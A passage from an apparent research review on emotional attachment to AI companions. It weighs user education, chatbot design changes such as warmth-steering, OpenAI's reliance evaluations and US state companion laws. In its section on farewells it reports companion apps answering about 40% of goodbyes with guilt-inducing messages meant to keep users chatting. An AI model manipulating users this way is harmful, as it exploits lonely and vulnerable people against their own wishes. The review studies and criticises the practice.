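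Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 of them. A 52-year-old man considered himself "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual baby with her. Yet he called their world "make-believe" and said he was not ready to believe that she truly had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it". Most interviewees who felt this tension said that conversations seemed real at the time, and that they remembered otherwise only when they deliberately reflected.

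Some users also valued their companion for qualities that no human has. A woman whose disability makes it hard for her to leave home said that her Replika probably wouldn't reject her or walk away. Another woman was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a holiday from her, and solved the problem by erasing the conversation from its memory. Telling these users that their companion is a machine would only remind them of something they already use to their advantage.

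But many Replika users hold beliefs that education might change. About half of the 15 interviewed credited it with genuinely human qualities. In the survey, 27% of Replika users thought some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. AI scientists publicly disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, so a teacher can say with more confidence that a chatbot isn't human than that no AI could feel anything.

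The interviews show that people can be attached to a companion they know is a machine, but not how often that knowledge prevents attachment, because Manoli and colleagues recruited only heavy users. Someone who tried Replika, reflected that it was a program and lost interest would not have qualified.

The more human a companion seems to users, the more its loss tends to hurt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how users described losing a companion, for instance after an update changed it. Those who had treated it as a partner, soulmate or relative described grief and heartbreak, while those who had thought of it in less human terms were mostly frustrated with the service. However, calling a chatbot a partner may result from attachment as much as cause it, and people can use the word without believing that the chatbot is a person.

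### Risk information and companionship

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether learning about the risks of AI makes people less comfortable using it for several purposes, including companionship. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the standard line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window.

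The other 384 people first read cards about the risks of AI. Each card explained one risk, gave an example from a conversation about health, and pointed out what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Two of the four groups read about risks specific to health, and the other two read about more general ones. Within each pair, one group also learned why the risks arise, for instance because chatbots generate text from probabilities. Participants rated how important each card was and wrote a short reflection, so they engaged with the material more than most people do with a warning.

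Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations with ChatGPT, about diabetes, depressed feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards, participants rated their general trust in AI for health information. They also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and using web search, for each of five tasks. The researchers then calculated:

preference for AI = comfort with a chatbot − comfort with web search

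The cards lowered general trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, an effect size of −0.45. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones did (d = −0.26). Explaining why the risks arise had no clear additional effect.

The cards' effect on people's preference for AI over search depended on the task. In the table below, a negative number means the cards made AI less attractive, and the 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

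| Task | Effect of the cards (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | −0.30 to +0.09 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.14 |

The effects on medical questions and help with a condition were statistically significant. The effect on therapeutic support narrowly missed significance in the researchers' main test, although its interval excluded zero. Companionship was the only task for which all five groups preferred AI to search, and the cards hardly changed that preference.

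The cards may still have had an effect on companionship. The interval extends to −0.26, which is close to the estimated effect on medical questions, and Zhou and colleagues analysed each task separately instead of testing whether the effects differed. The comparisons between tasks were also exploratory, unlike the preregistered result on trust.

Web search is also a poor comparison for chatbots used for companionship, because it doesn't provide company. Participants could have come to distrust chatbots a great deal and still preferred one to a search engine when lonely. A comparison with phoning a friend would have been more informative about overreliance.

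The content of the cards may matter as much as the comparison. The cards were about using AI for health information, and an example of a bad medical answer gives a lonely person little reason to look for company elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being immediately available and not judging them, and notice these qualities more easily than the risks. Some participants defended features the cards had warned about. One wrote, "I wouldn't use my chatGPT at all if it DIDN'T seem so humanlike". Others thought the risks mainly affected other people.

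The experiment also had no follow-up, and participants read a prewritten conversation about loneliness instead of having one of their own. So it tested whether distrust of AI's health information spreads to companionship, not whether information can weaken a bond that someone already has.

### What participants already knew

Before anyone read the cards, Zhou and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of AI with two questions. In the comparison group, the people who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident they could judge when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust mainly among people with little knowledge, which brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants.

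Confidence in deciding when to use AI did not change significantly overall (d = −0.14). It rose only among participants who already understood AI well, and it fell among those who dislike thinking analytically. The researchers suggest that warnings help only people who know enough to act on them, which is a reason to teach AI literacy as well as issue warnings.

A two-question test is a crude measure of knowledge. The three significant results also came from ten exploratory comparisons, so the finding on trust could be due to chance, though the finding on confidence is stronger. The analysis didn't cover preference for AI as a companion, so it doesn't show whether better-informed people find AI companionship less appealing.

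### The argument that reminders could backfire

Reminders target a more relevant belief than Zhou and colleagues' cards did, because they address what the companion is rather than whether its answers are accurate. But Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case.

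They expect reminders to fail because people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human. They cite several studies in which people who knew this still became strongly attached, such as Manoli and colleagues' interviews.

They also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and so won't judge them, tease them or turn a whole school against them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. A reminder might therefore reassure a nervous user that it is safe to disclose more, which would deepen the bond. Campos-Castillo adds, in an interview with Higley (2026, *Ask the expert*), that disclosing more would increase the risk to the user's privacy, because companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have.

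Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also distress users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human. For someone who feels that nobody else cares, a reminder could make the loneliness worse. Their gravest worry is that a vulnerable user might come to see suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They mention that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, but this doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

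In their transcripts, Nguyen and colleagues found some support for the concern about distress. Negative emotions appeared alongside emotional dependence on the AI ten times, including the case of the user who was sad to be venting to a chatbot. But she had that thought unprompted, so her case doesn't show what a reminder would have added. Other users may have been upset about whatever they had come to discuss.

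The argument also has an internal tension. Reminders that change nothing because users already know the facts shouldn't cause much harm either. And if reminders do harm by drawing attention to a painful fact at a bad moment, doing so at a calmer moment might help someone step back. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo partly accept this. They don't oppose all reminders, and they say the risk probably depends on the conversation. They want researchers to find out when a product should show reminders and when it should pause them.

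### Experiments with labels and descriptions

The best experimental evidence in favour of reminders comes from a study of how a label affects closeness to a stranger. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 university students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with an online partner. The partner's replies had in fact been written in advance, either by real students or by an AI model playing fictional ones.

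In one part of the study, the researchers told some participants that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, whether or not this was true. Participants who believed they were talking to a human felt closer to the AI than to the real students, apparently because the AI revealed more about itself. Those who were told their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner, but they still felt some closeness.

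So knowing that a partner is an AI makes a difference. But the experiment compared people who knew this with people who believed they were talking to a human, and users of companions such as Replika usually know they are talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows the effect of learning this, which may be larger than the effect of being reminded of it. It also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among those Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

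For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people in places such as shopping venues and a museum to chat with Jackie, a companion on the Replika app. Everyone knew that Jackie was an AI. Before the 15-minute chat, half read that Jackie offered connection "based on their deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that Jackie was engineered to simulate a social role without any mind or emotion behind it.

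People who had read the "mindless" description saw less potential for feeling in tune with Jackie, but the description made no clear difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or fulfil them. A sentence or two about a chatbot's nature may therefore affect one part of its appeal for at least 15 minutes.

This evidence is weak, though. Each group had only 23 people, and the significant result only just passed the usual threshold. The researchers' checks did not clearly show that the descriptions changed whether people thought Jackie had a mind. Everyone read one of the two descriptions, so the "mindless" text may have lowered the ratings or the "minded" text may have raised them. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion.

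Most participants also had little belief that AI can feel even before they read about Jackie, with an average score of 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. Banks and Li question what repeated reminders would achieve for people who are already this sceptical, and worry that they could deprive some users of helpful support. A lawmaker trying to prevent dependence might count the same loss of closeness as a success. Everyone sees the same notice, whether the companion is helping them or they are becoming dependent on it.

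Despite these problems, there is a reasonable case for reminders. They could correct the minority of users who think a companion has human feelings. They could also reach people mid-conversation, when Manoli and colleagues' interviewees said the companion felt most real. The experiments on phishing and sharing news suggest that people sometimes fail to use what they know until something reminds them, so a user who already knows that Replika is a program might still benefit from a prompt.

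Whether disclosure weakens attachment may depend on when it happens. Kleinert and colleagues, like Banks and Li, studied first encounters and gave people the information before any bond had formed. A notice on the first day might discourage someone from treating a chatbot as a partner, but someone who has had that partner for a year has already accepted that it is a machine and may have arranged much of their emotional life around it.

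### Three weeks with Replika

A longer trial provides the best evidence from continued use that beliefs about a chatbot still matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

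The researchers used a 22-item questionnaire to measure how much Replika users anthropomorphised it, with questions such as whether Replika could feel pain or was conscious of itself. Users who anthropomorphised Replika more also said that it had affected their social lives more. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Users who had wanted company or support more at the start also anthropomorphised it more (0.40), but lonelier users did not (0.03).

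Guingrich and Graziano combined these results in a model with three steps: wanting to connect leads people to see human qualities in the chatbot, which in turn increases its effect on their social lives. The link from wanting connection to anthropomorphism has a strength of 0.54, and the link from anthropomorphism to social effects has a strength of 0.30. Multiplying them gives the strength of the whole route:

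0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

The total association between wanting to connect and social effects was 0.29, and a little over half of it runs through anthropomorphism. If the model is correct, a lesson that persuaded everyone that Replika has no human qualities would remove that part, but not the wish for company that led people to see those qualities.

But the trial can't show that the model is correct. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games, but they didn't randomize what people believed about Replika. People who enjoyed their conversations may have come to see the chatbot as more human as a result. Some people may also give high ratings to everything. Those who rated the word games as more humanlike also reported larger social effects from playing them (0.33), even though word games are unlikely to influence people emotionally.

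People who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to say that it had helped their relationships, which also complicates the case for reducing harm by correcting users' beliefs. These were their own impressions, and their scores on a separate measure of social health showed no such pattern. But if seeing Replika as humanlike did cause the benefit, a lesson that changed that view would remove the benefit too.

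The trial measured social effects, not attachment, and few of its participants seem to have become dependent. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. People paid to try a companion may respond differently from people who seek one out.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues that did measure attachment. The researchers asked 89 people to discuss personal and emotional subjects with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Those who saw it as more human were somewhat more attached, but here too the attachment could have come first.

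### AI literacy and attachment in surveys

If misunderstanding AI caused attachment, people who understand it better should be less attached. Surveys offer only limited support for this. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, Replika users felt far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, and rated their own AI literacy slightly lower (5.13 compared with 5.43, d = 0.26). But the Replika users were also older on average, had less education and lower incomes, and had chosen a product designed for companionship. Any of these differences could explain the gap in attachment.

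Zhang and Sreepada (2026), in *Seeking With Sentiment*, surveyed 900 American adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. More attached users trusted AI more, but the link was weaker among people with higher literacy, which suggests that literacy may affect how much attachment leads people to trust AI. Each extra point of attachment on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.35 points more trust among people with low literacy and 0.27 points more among those with high literacy.

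This could mean that people who understand AI are better at separating their feelings from their judgement of its reliability. But the difference is small, and other results in the survey point the other way. Among people with high literacy, attachment was more closely linked to asking AI about health and politics than it was among others. Literacy made no detectable difference to the link between attachment and asking for personal advice, such as help with a relationship. Of these uses, personal advice is the closest to emotional reliance and was the most strongly associated with attachment.

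Zhang and Sreepada expected the link between attachment and trust to be weaker among people who saw AI as risky, but it was stronger. An attached user may worry about AI in general but still trust the one they talk to.

None of these surveys can show whether teaching people about AI would change their attachment. Attachment could instead increase knowledge, since someone who talks to a chatbot every night may learn a lot about how it works. Such a person may also score highly because they feel confident using AI. The questionnaire that Zhang and Sreepada used includes statements such as "I can skillfully use AI applications or products", which measure that confidence more than knowledge of what AI is.

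Surveys of current users can also miss a benefit of education. Suppose 200 people are about to try a companion app, and 100 of them have had a lesson on how chatbots work. If the lesson puts 50 of them off, a survey of users a year later will include only the other 50 and the 100 who never had the lesson. If the two groups are equally attached, the survey will find no link between knowledge and attachment, even though the lesson kept 50 people from starting.

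## How much does the assistant's design affect reliance, compared with education?

A chatbot's warmth affects how attached people become to it, although the average effect over a month is modest. The best evidence is a randomised trial in which people talked to versions of one model that differed mainly in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Trials of education have rarely measured attachment, so the two approaches can be compared only by rough calculation.

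### Adjusting a model's warmth from the inside

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. They wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond with the user through, for example, simulating emotion, claiming lived experience, disclosing things about itself and appearing personally invested in the user.

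The researchers changed the model's internal workings rather than giving it an instruction such as "be warm", because users can undo an instruction. When simulated users asked models given such instructions to change their manner halfway through a conversation, the models' scores for relationship-seeking moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers before it chooses the next word. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples that each paired a reply inviting a bond with a reply keeping its distance. From these they trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one middle layer makes the inviting kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant kind more likely:

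new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the steering vector changes the model's activations. If an activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, a λ of 0.5 raises the activation to 2.2, a λ of −1 lowers it to 1.6, and a λ of 0 leaves it unchanged. The researchers used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) on Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. At these settings the model stayed coherent and did about as well as before on most standard tests, so a difference in attachment is unlikely to come from one version being more capable.

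In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional subjects or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

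### More attachment, but no better health

People who talked to relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) became more attached than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All the measures in the table use 100-point scales.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.34 |
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.04 |
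| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Reliance (wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice) | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

Attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. So a developer who toned down a gushing chatbot only slightly could make it more attractive. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimate that the typical 2025 model behaved like their own model at a λ of about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

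These differences probably overstate what a realistic redesign would achieve, because they compare versions warmer than the original model with versions colder than it, and few companies would change a product that much. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, more than three times the effect of the chatbot's warmth. Part of that gap may come from the questions used to measure reliance, since someone who talks about a quarrel with a sister has more chances to act on the chatbot's advice than someone who debates tax. Still, what people use a chatbot for seems to matter at least as much as how warmly it replies, and a lesson might influence what they use it for.

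Warmer chatbots increased attachment but brought no measurable lasting benefit. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups had the same emotional health, and the small difference in their social health could have been due to chance. The warmer versions did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. The average participant would therefore have lost little by using a cooler chatbot. However, the participants were a cross-section of British adults, and a housebound user who relies on a chatbot for company might lose more.

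### Liking less and wanting more

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. Separation distress rose in every group over the month, and it rose faster with more relationship-seeking versions. Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something and wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues consider it an early sign of dependence when wanting grows as liking fades.

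Of the participants, 23% were classed as showing this pattern. There was about one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version of the assistant instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also talked about emotional subjects, as users of AI companions usually do, there was one extra case for every 11.

"Dependence" may be too strong a word for what the trial measured. It assessed "wanting" with a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sorry that something is ending without having trouble stopping. At the end, participants could also choose to spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, but the rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups as a whole. The clearest effects of design are therefore on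 self-reported feelings, a weakness this trial shares with many trials of education.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, but relationship-seeking appeals to people most in the first conversation and less over time. This training could therefore make models warmer than their long-term users would choose. Across the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues tested, scores for relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

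### Voice, topic and time

Another four-week trial found that design had much smaller effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

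With time spent held constant, people who used the chatbot's voices ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who used text, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations lowered dependence by 0.06 points compared with open-ended ones. These effects are statistically significant but tiny, and the voice results are the opposite of what you would expect if more human-sounding chatbots created more dependence. The voices' advantage also disappeared among people who used them for longer.

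Time spent was more clearly associated with harm. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already growing attached or having a bad month may have talked for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also had no group that avoided chatbots, so they can't say whether four weeks of ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

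The two trials conflict less than they seem to. A more expressive voice is a weaker change than a chatbot that claims to have feelings and to care about the user. The adjusted comparison also holds time constant, so it would miss any dependence that the engaging voice caused through longer use. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with that voice, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes they spent with text. Most participants also had very little dependence early on, with an average of 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week.

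If heavy use is the problem, limiting time might help more than making the assistant less warm. Voluntary daily limits reduced social media use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but nobody knows whether they would reduce attachment to a chatbot.

### The style that teenagers prefer

Neither trial included children. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15. Parents and children all read two short conversations in which a student complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot promised always to be there to listen, while the "transparent" one gave similar advice in a more neutral tone and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

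Of the young people who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, two-thirds chose the relational chatbot and 14% chose the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. Young people rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the transparent one, an effect size of about 0.6, which is large for a change of wording.

But nobody in the study talked to a chatbot. Readers rated the chatbot from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close", and some may have been rating its manner rather than any bond they felt with it. The transparent version also combined a reminder of what AI is with a cooler tone toward children, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

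Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful because the difference in those ratings was not statistically significant, but the evidence for that is thin. The relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a larger difference than the statistically significant 0.31 points for trust. Making a chatbot less relational might make it somewhat less useful to children as well as less attractive.

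The young people who preferred the relational chatbot had more strained family relationships, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one. The gap in anxiety was about 0.6 standard deviations. Choosing a transcript can't have caused the anxiety, so it's more likely that troubled children find a warm chatbot more appealing. If so, a warm chatbot attracts the users a school would most want to protect, who also have the most reason to ignore a lesson telling them to do without it.

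Adults don't always respond to warmth this way. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) asked more than 4,000 people in four countries to rate conversations between chatbots and users, most of them simulated. Companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond, made people like and trust the chatbot less. The effect was stronger among women and older people.

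The conversations used in each study may explain part of the contrast. Anthis and colleagues included chatbots that claimed to have bodies or romantic ties, sometimes in reply to a plain factual question, whereas Kim and colleagues showed a kind reply to an upset child. Flattery is also easier to dislike when it is addressed to someone else. Both studies tested observers, so neither can be used to predict what a person feels after weeks of talking to an AI companion.

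### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some features of companion apps are harder to defend than warmth. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The companion answered about 40% of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss.

The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The messages increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, since people normally stop after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement.

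Teaching people to recognise a guilt-inducing farewell may not help them leave, because someone who is angry at being manipulated has already noticed that something is wrong and may still stay to argue. A developer can remove the message, and the user loses nothing of value. The company might not lose much either, since the same experiments found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app.

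### What OpenAI changed, and what its scores measure

The best-documented change to a widely used assistant is OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts helped to develop the update. OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses falling short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, the reduction varied by topic, and the topics included emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

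OpenAI also introduced a test of emotional reliance. The model responds to difficult conversations, and another language model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence or attachment. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August model to 97.6% for the October model. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encouraged dependence.

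Later results are less uniform. The table compares newer models with the ones they replaced. Each row is a different test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test of emotional reliance | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, real users' prompts (July 2026) | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Voice, synthetic prompts (July 2026) | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Text, long simulated conversations (August 2026) | 0.989 | 0.961 |
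| Text, rules for under-18s (August 2026) | 0.937 | 0.921 |

The voice scores are for the larger voice model in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), and the text scores are for the Sol model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). None of the three declines is statistically significant, so they may be noise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. In long simulated conversations, the smaller GPT-6 models performed about as well as their predecessors.

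The voice results also show why high scores should be interpreted cautiously. The new model improved a lot on prompts that OpenAI wrote to test its rules, but not on prompts from real users. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep steering the model towards unsafe replies. Users who are attached to the assistant and want it to say it loves them are likely to be persistent too.

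More importantly, all of these tests grade the model's replies, and none measures users' dependence. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that it is his only friend, and it replies kindly that it is glad to help and suggests that he call his brother. That reply would pass even if he didn't call and came back every night. The model could score 100% while he became steadily more dependent. Kirk and colleagues' trial makes it plausible that better replies lead to less attachment, but they changed the chatbot's general manner, whereas OpenAI trained its model to follow particular rules. A more direct test would be to check whether OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who seem unusually attached falls after an update.

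Outside testers may also judge a product more harshly than its maker does. In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict covers the whole product, so it is not a direct check on the reliance scores.

### Distress when a companion changes

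A design change can hurt the people it is supposed to help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that after Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s was meant to protect them, but several users described it as "absolute hell". In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports a newer study in which some users also grieved after a companion's personality changed.

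These accounts show that the distress is real, but not how common it is. *"Death" of a Chatbot* draws on posts in five Reddit communities devoted to relationships with AI, and people who felt relieved or didn't notice an update had less reason to post. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers a hint from a broader sample. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. When a chatbot abruptly turns formal, someone attached to it may feel rejected.

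The distress is more a reason to make changes carefully than a reason to avoid them. Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, while those who thought an update might be reversible kept trying to restore the old companion. A company could give notice, say plainly that the change is permanent, and let people end the relationship in their own time. It could also start with new accounts. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who began with a relationship-avoiding version had no warmer companion to miss, and they liked that version more over the weeks.

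Education has an advantage over redesign because it leaves the companion unchanged and lets the user decide when to cut down. But that advantage depends on the company not changing the companion either, and companies update their models for many reasons unrelated to safety.

### Multiplying reach by effect

A small effect on everyone can prevent more overreliance than a large effect on a few people. For a rough comparison, multiply three numbers:

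reduction in overreliance = share of users reached × effect on those users × share of the effect that remains

Suppose education reaches 40% of users and cuts overreliance among them by 20%, and half of that effect is left after a year. The total reduction is then 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 4%. Now suppose a design change reaches everyone, cuts overreliance by 10% and stays in place. The total reduction is 1.00 × 0.10 × 1.00 = 10%. This is 2.5 times the reduction from education, although the design change has half the initial effect on each person it reaches.

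These figures are invented. Given Common Sense Media's survey, a reach of 40% is plausible for a school talk on using AI safely, but optimistic for a full course. Assuming that only half of the effect is lost in a year is somewhat generous, given how quickly most lessons on misinformation faded.

The pattern of wanting the assistant more but liking it less gives a rough check on the estimate for design. If 23% of participants showed this pattern overall, one extra case for every 23 people using relationship-seeking versions implies rates of about 25% with those versions and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, a relative reduction of about a sixth. A realistic redesign would be milder, so 10% is a reasonable guess if the pattern is related to overreliance. The 20% estimate for education has no comparable support.

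The table changes the assumptions to find out when education catches up.

| Assumption | Education | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4% | 10% |
| Education's effect doesn't fade | 8% | 10% |
| Education reaches everyone, and half the effect fades | 10% | 10% |
| Education reaches everyone and doesn't fade | 20% | 10% |
| Education cuts overreliance by 60% among those it reaches | 12% | 10% |
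| The design change covers products used by only 30% of users | 4% | 3% |

Fixing one of education's weaknesses would not make it more effective than the assistant's design at reducing overreliance, unless the improvement were very large. If its effects never faded, education would still be less effective than design, and if it reached everyone, the two would be equally effective. Education would be more effective if a course both reached everyone and had lasting effects, which might be possible in compulsory schooling but hardly among adults.

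Design most easily loses its advantage over education when users who miss an assistant's old warmth move to a competitor, since a company can change only its own product. This risk is smaller for people who use general assistants for comfort, because a few companies serve most of them. Far more of Kirk and colleagues' participants had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT than to dedicated companions. But users determined to have a romantic AI partner have many apps to choose from, and a redesign of ChatGPT may send them to one.

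The formula also assumes that overreliance is spread evenly among users. If the 40% who receive the lessons account for 80% of all overreliance, the reduction from education doubles to 8%. If they are mostly pupils who would never have had a problem, and account for only 10% of overreliance, the reduction falls to 1%. Pupils who overrely are hard to identify, so the lower figure is a real possibility. A programme that found heavy users and helped them directly could reduce overreliance much more than a general course.

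Education and design changes can be combined. If their effects were independent and the original figures held, together they would leave 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 of the overreliance, a reduction of 13.6%. But the effects may not be independent. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people 4.93 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI is conscious. A pupil who learns in one lesson that chatbots have no feelings may come to doubt it after talking every night to one that claims to have them. A less relationship-seeking design might therefore help education last, as well as reducing attachment directly.

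No trial seems to have compared the two by giving some people a lesson and others a redesigned chatbot, then measuring dependence in both groups. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot but taught no one about attachment, and the AI literacy trials tested only teaching. For now, the case for putting design first rests on one good experiment about attachment and on the fact that a redesigned chatbot also reaches people who never take a lesson.

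## What does the law require of developers, and can a warning satisfy it?

A notice that a chatbot is not human satisfies some laws on AI companions, but the newest laws also require developers to change how the product treats children. For adults, most US state laws on companions require little more than this notice and a referral to a helpline if the user mentions suicide. People who are harmed can also sue under ordinary product liability law, which generally doesn't let a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the product safer.

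### What twelve states require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 US states in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require operators, the companies that offer the chatbots, to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

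Ten of the twelve add protections for minors. The exceptions are Rhode Island and New York, which has since passed a second law. The table sorts the main rules by what they require.

| Demand | Examples | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users something | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, repeat the notice in long sessions, refer users in crisis to a helpline | All users |
| Change the product | Block sexual content, curb manipulative ways of prolonging a chat, provide parental controls | Minors |
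| Educate users | Promote parental controls through tutorials (California, from July 2027) | Parents |

The last row is nearly empty. New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, directs fines to suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, but suicide prevention doesn't teach people about AI. Legislators have mostly chosen the cheapest form of user education, a short notice inside the product, and left school courses to others.

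The design rules also vary in strength. Most states require "reasonable measures" to prevent certain behaviour, so an operator that tried sensibly and failed may have complied. Tobey and colleagues describe a stricter rule in Connecticut, where a company may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions.

### California's notices and what will replace them

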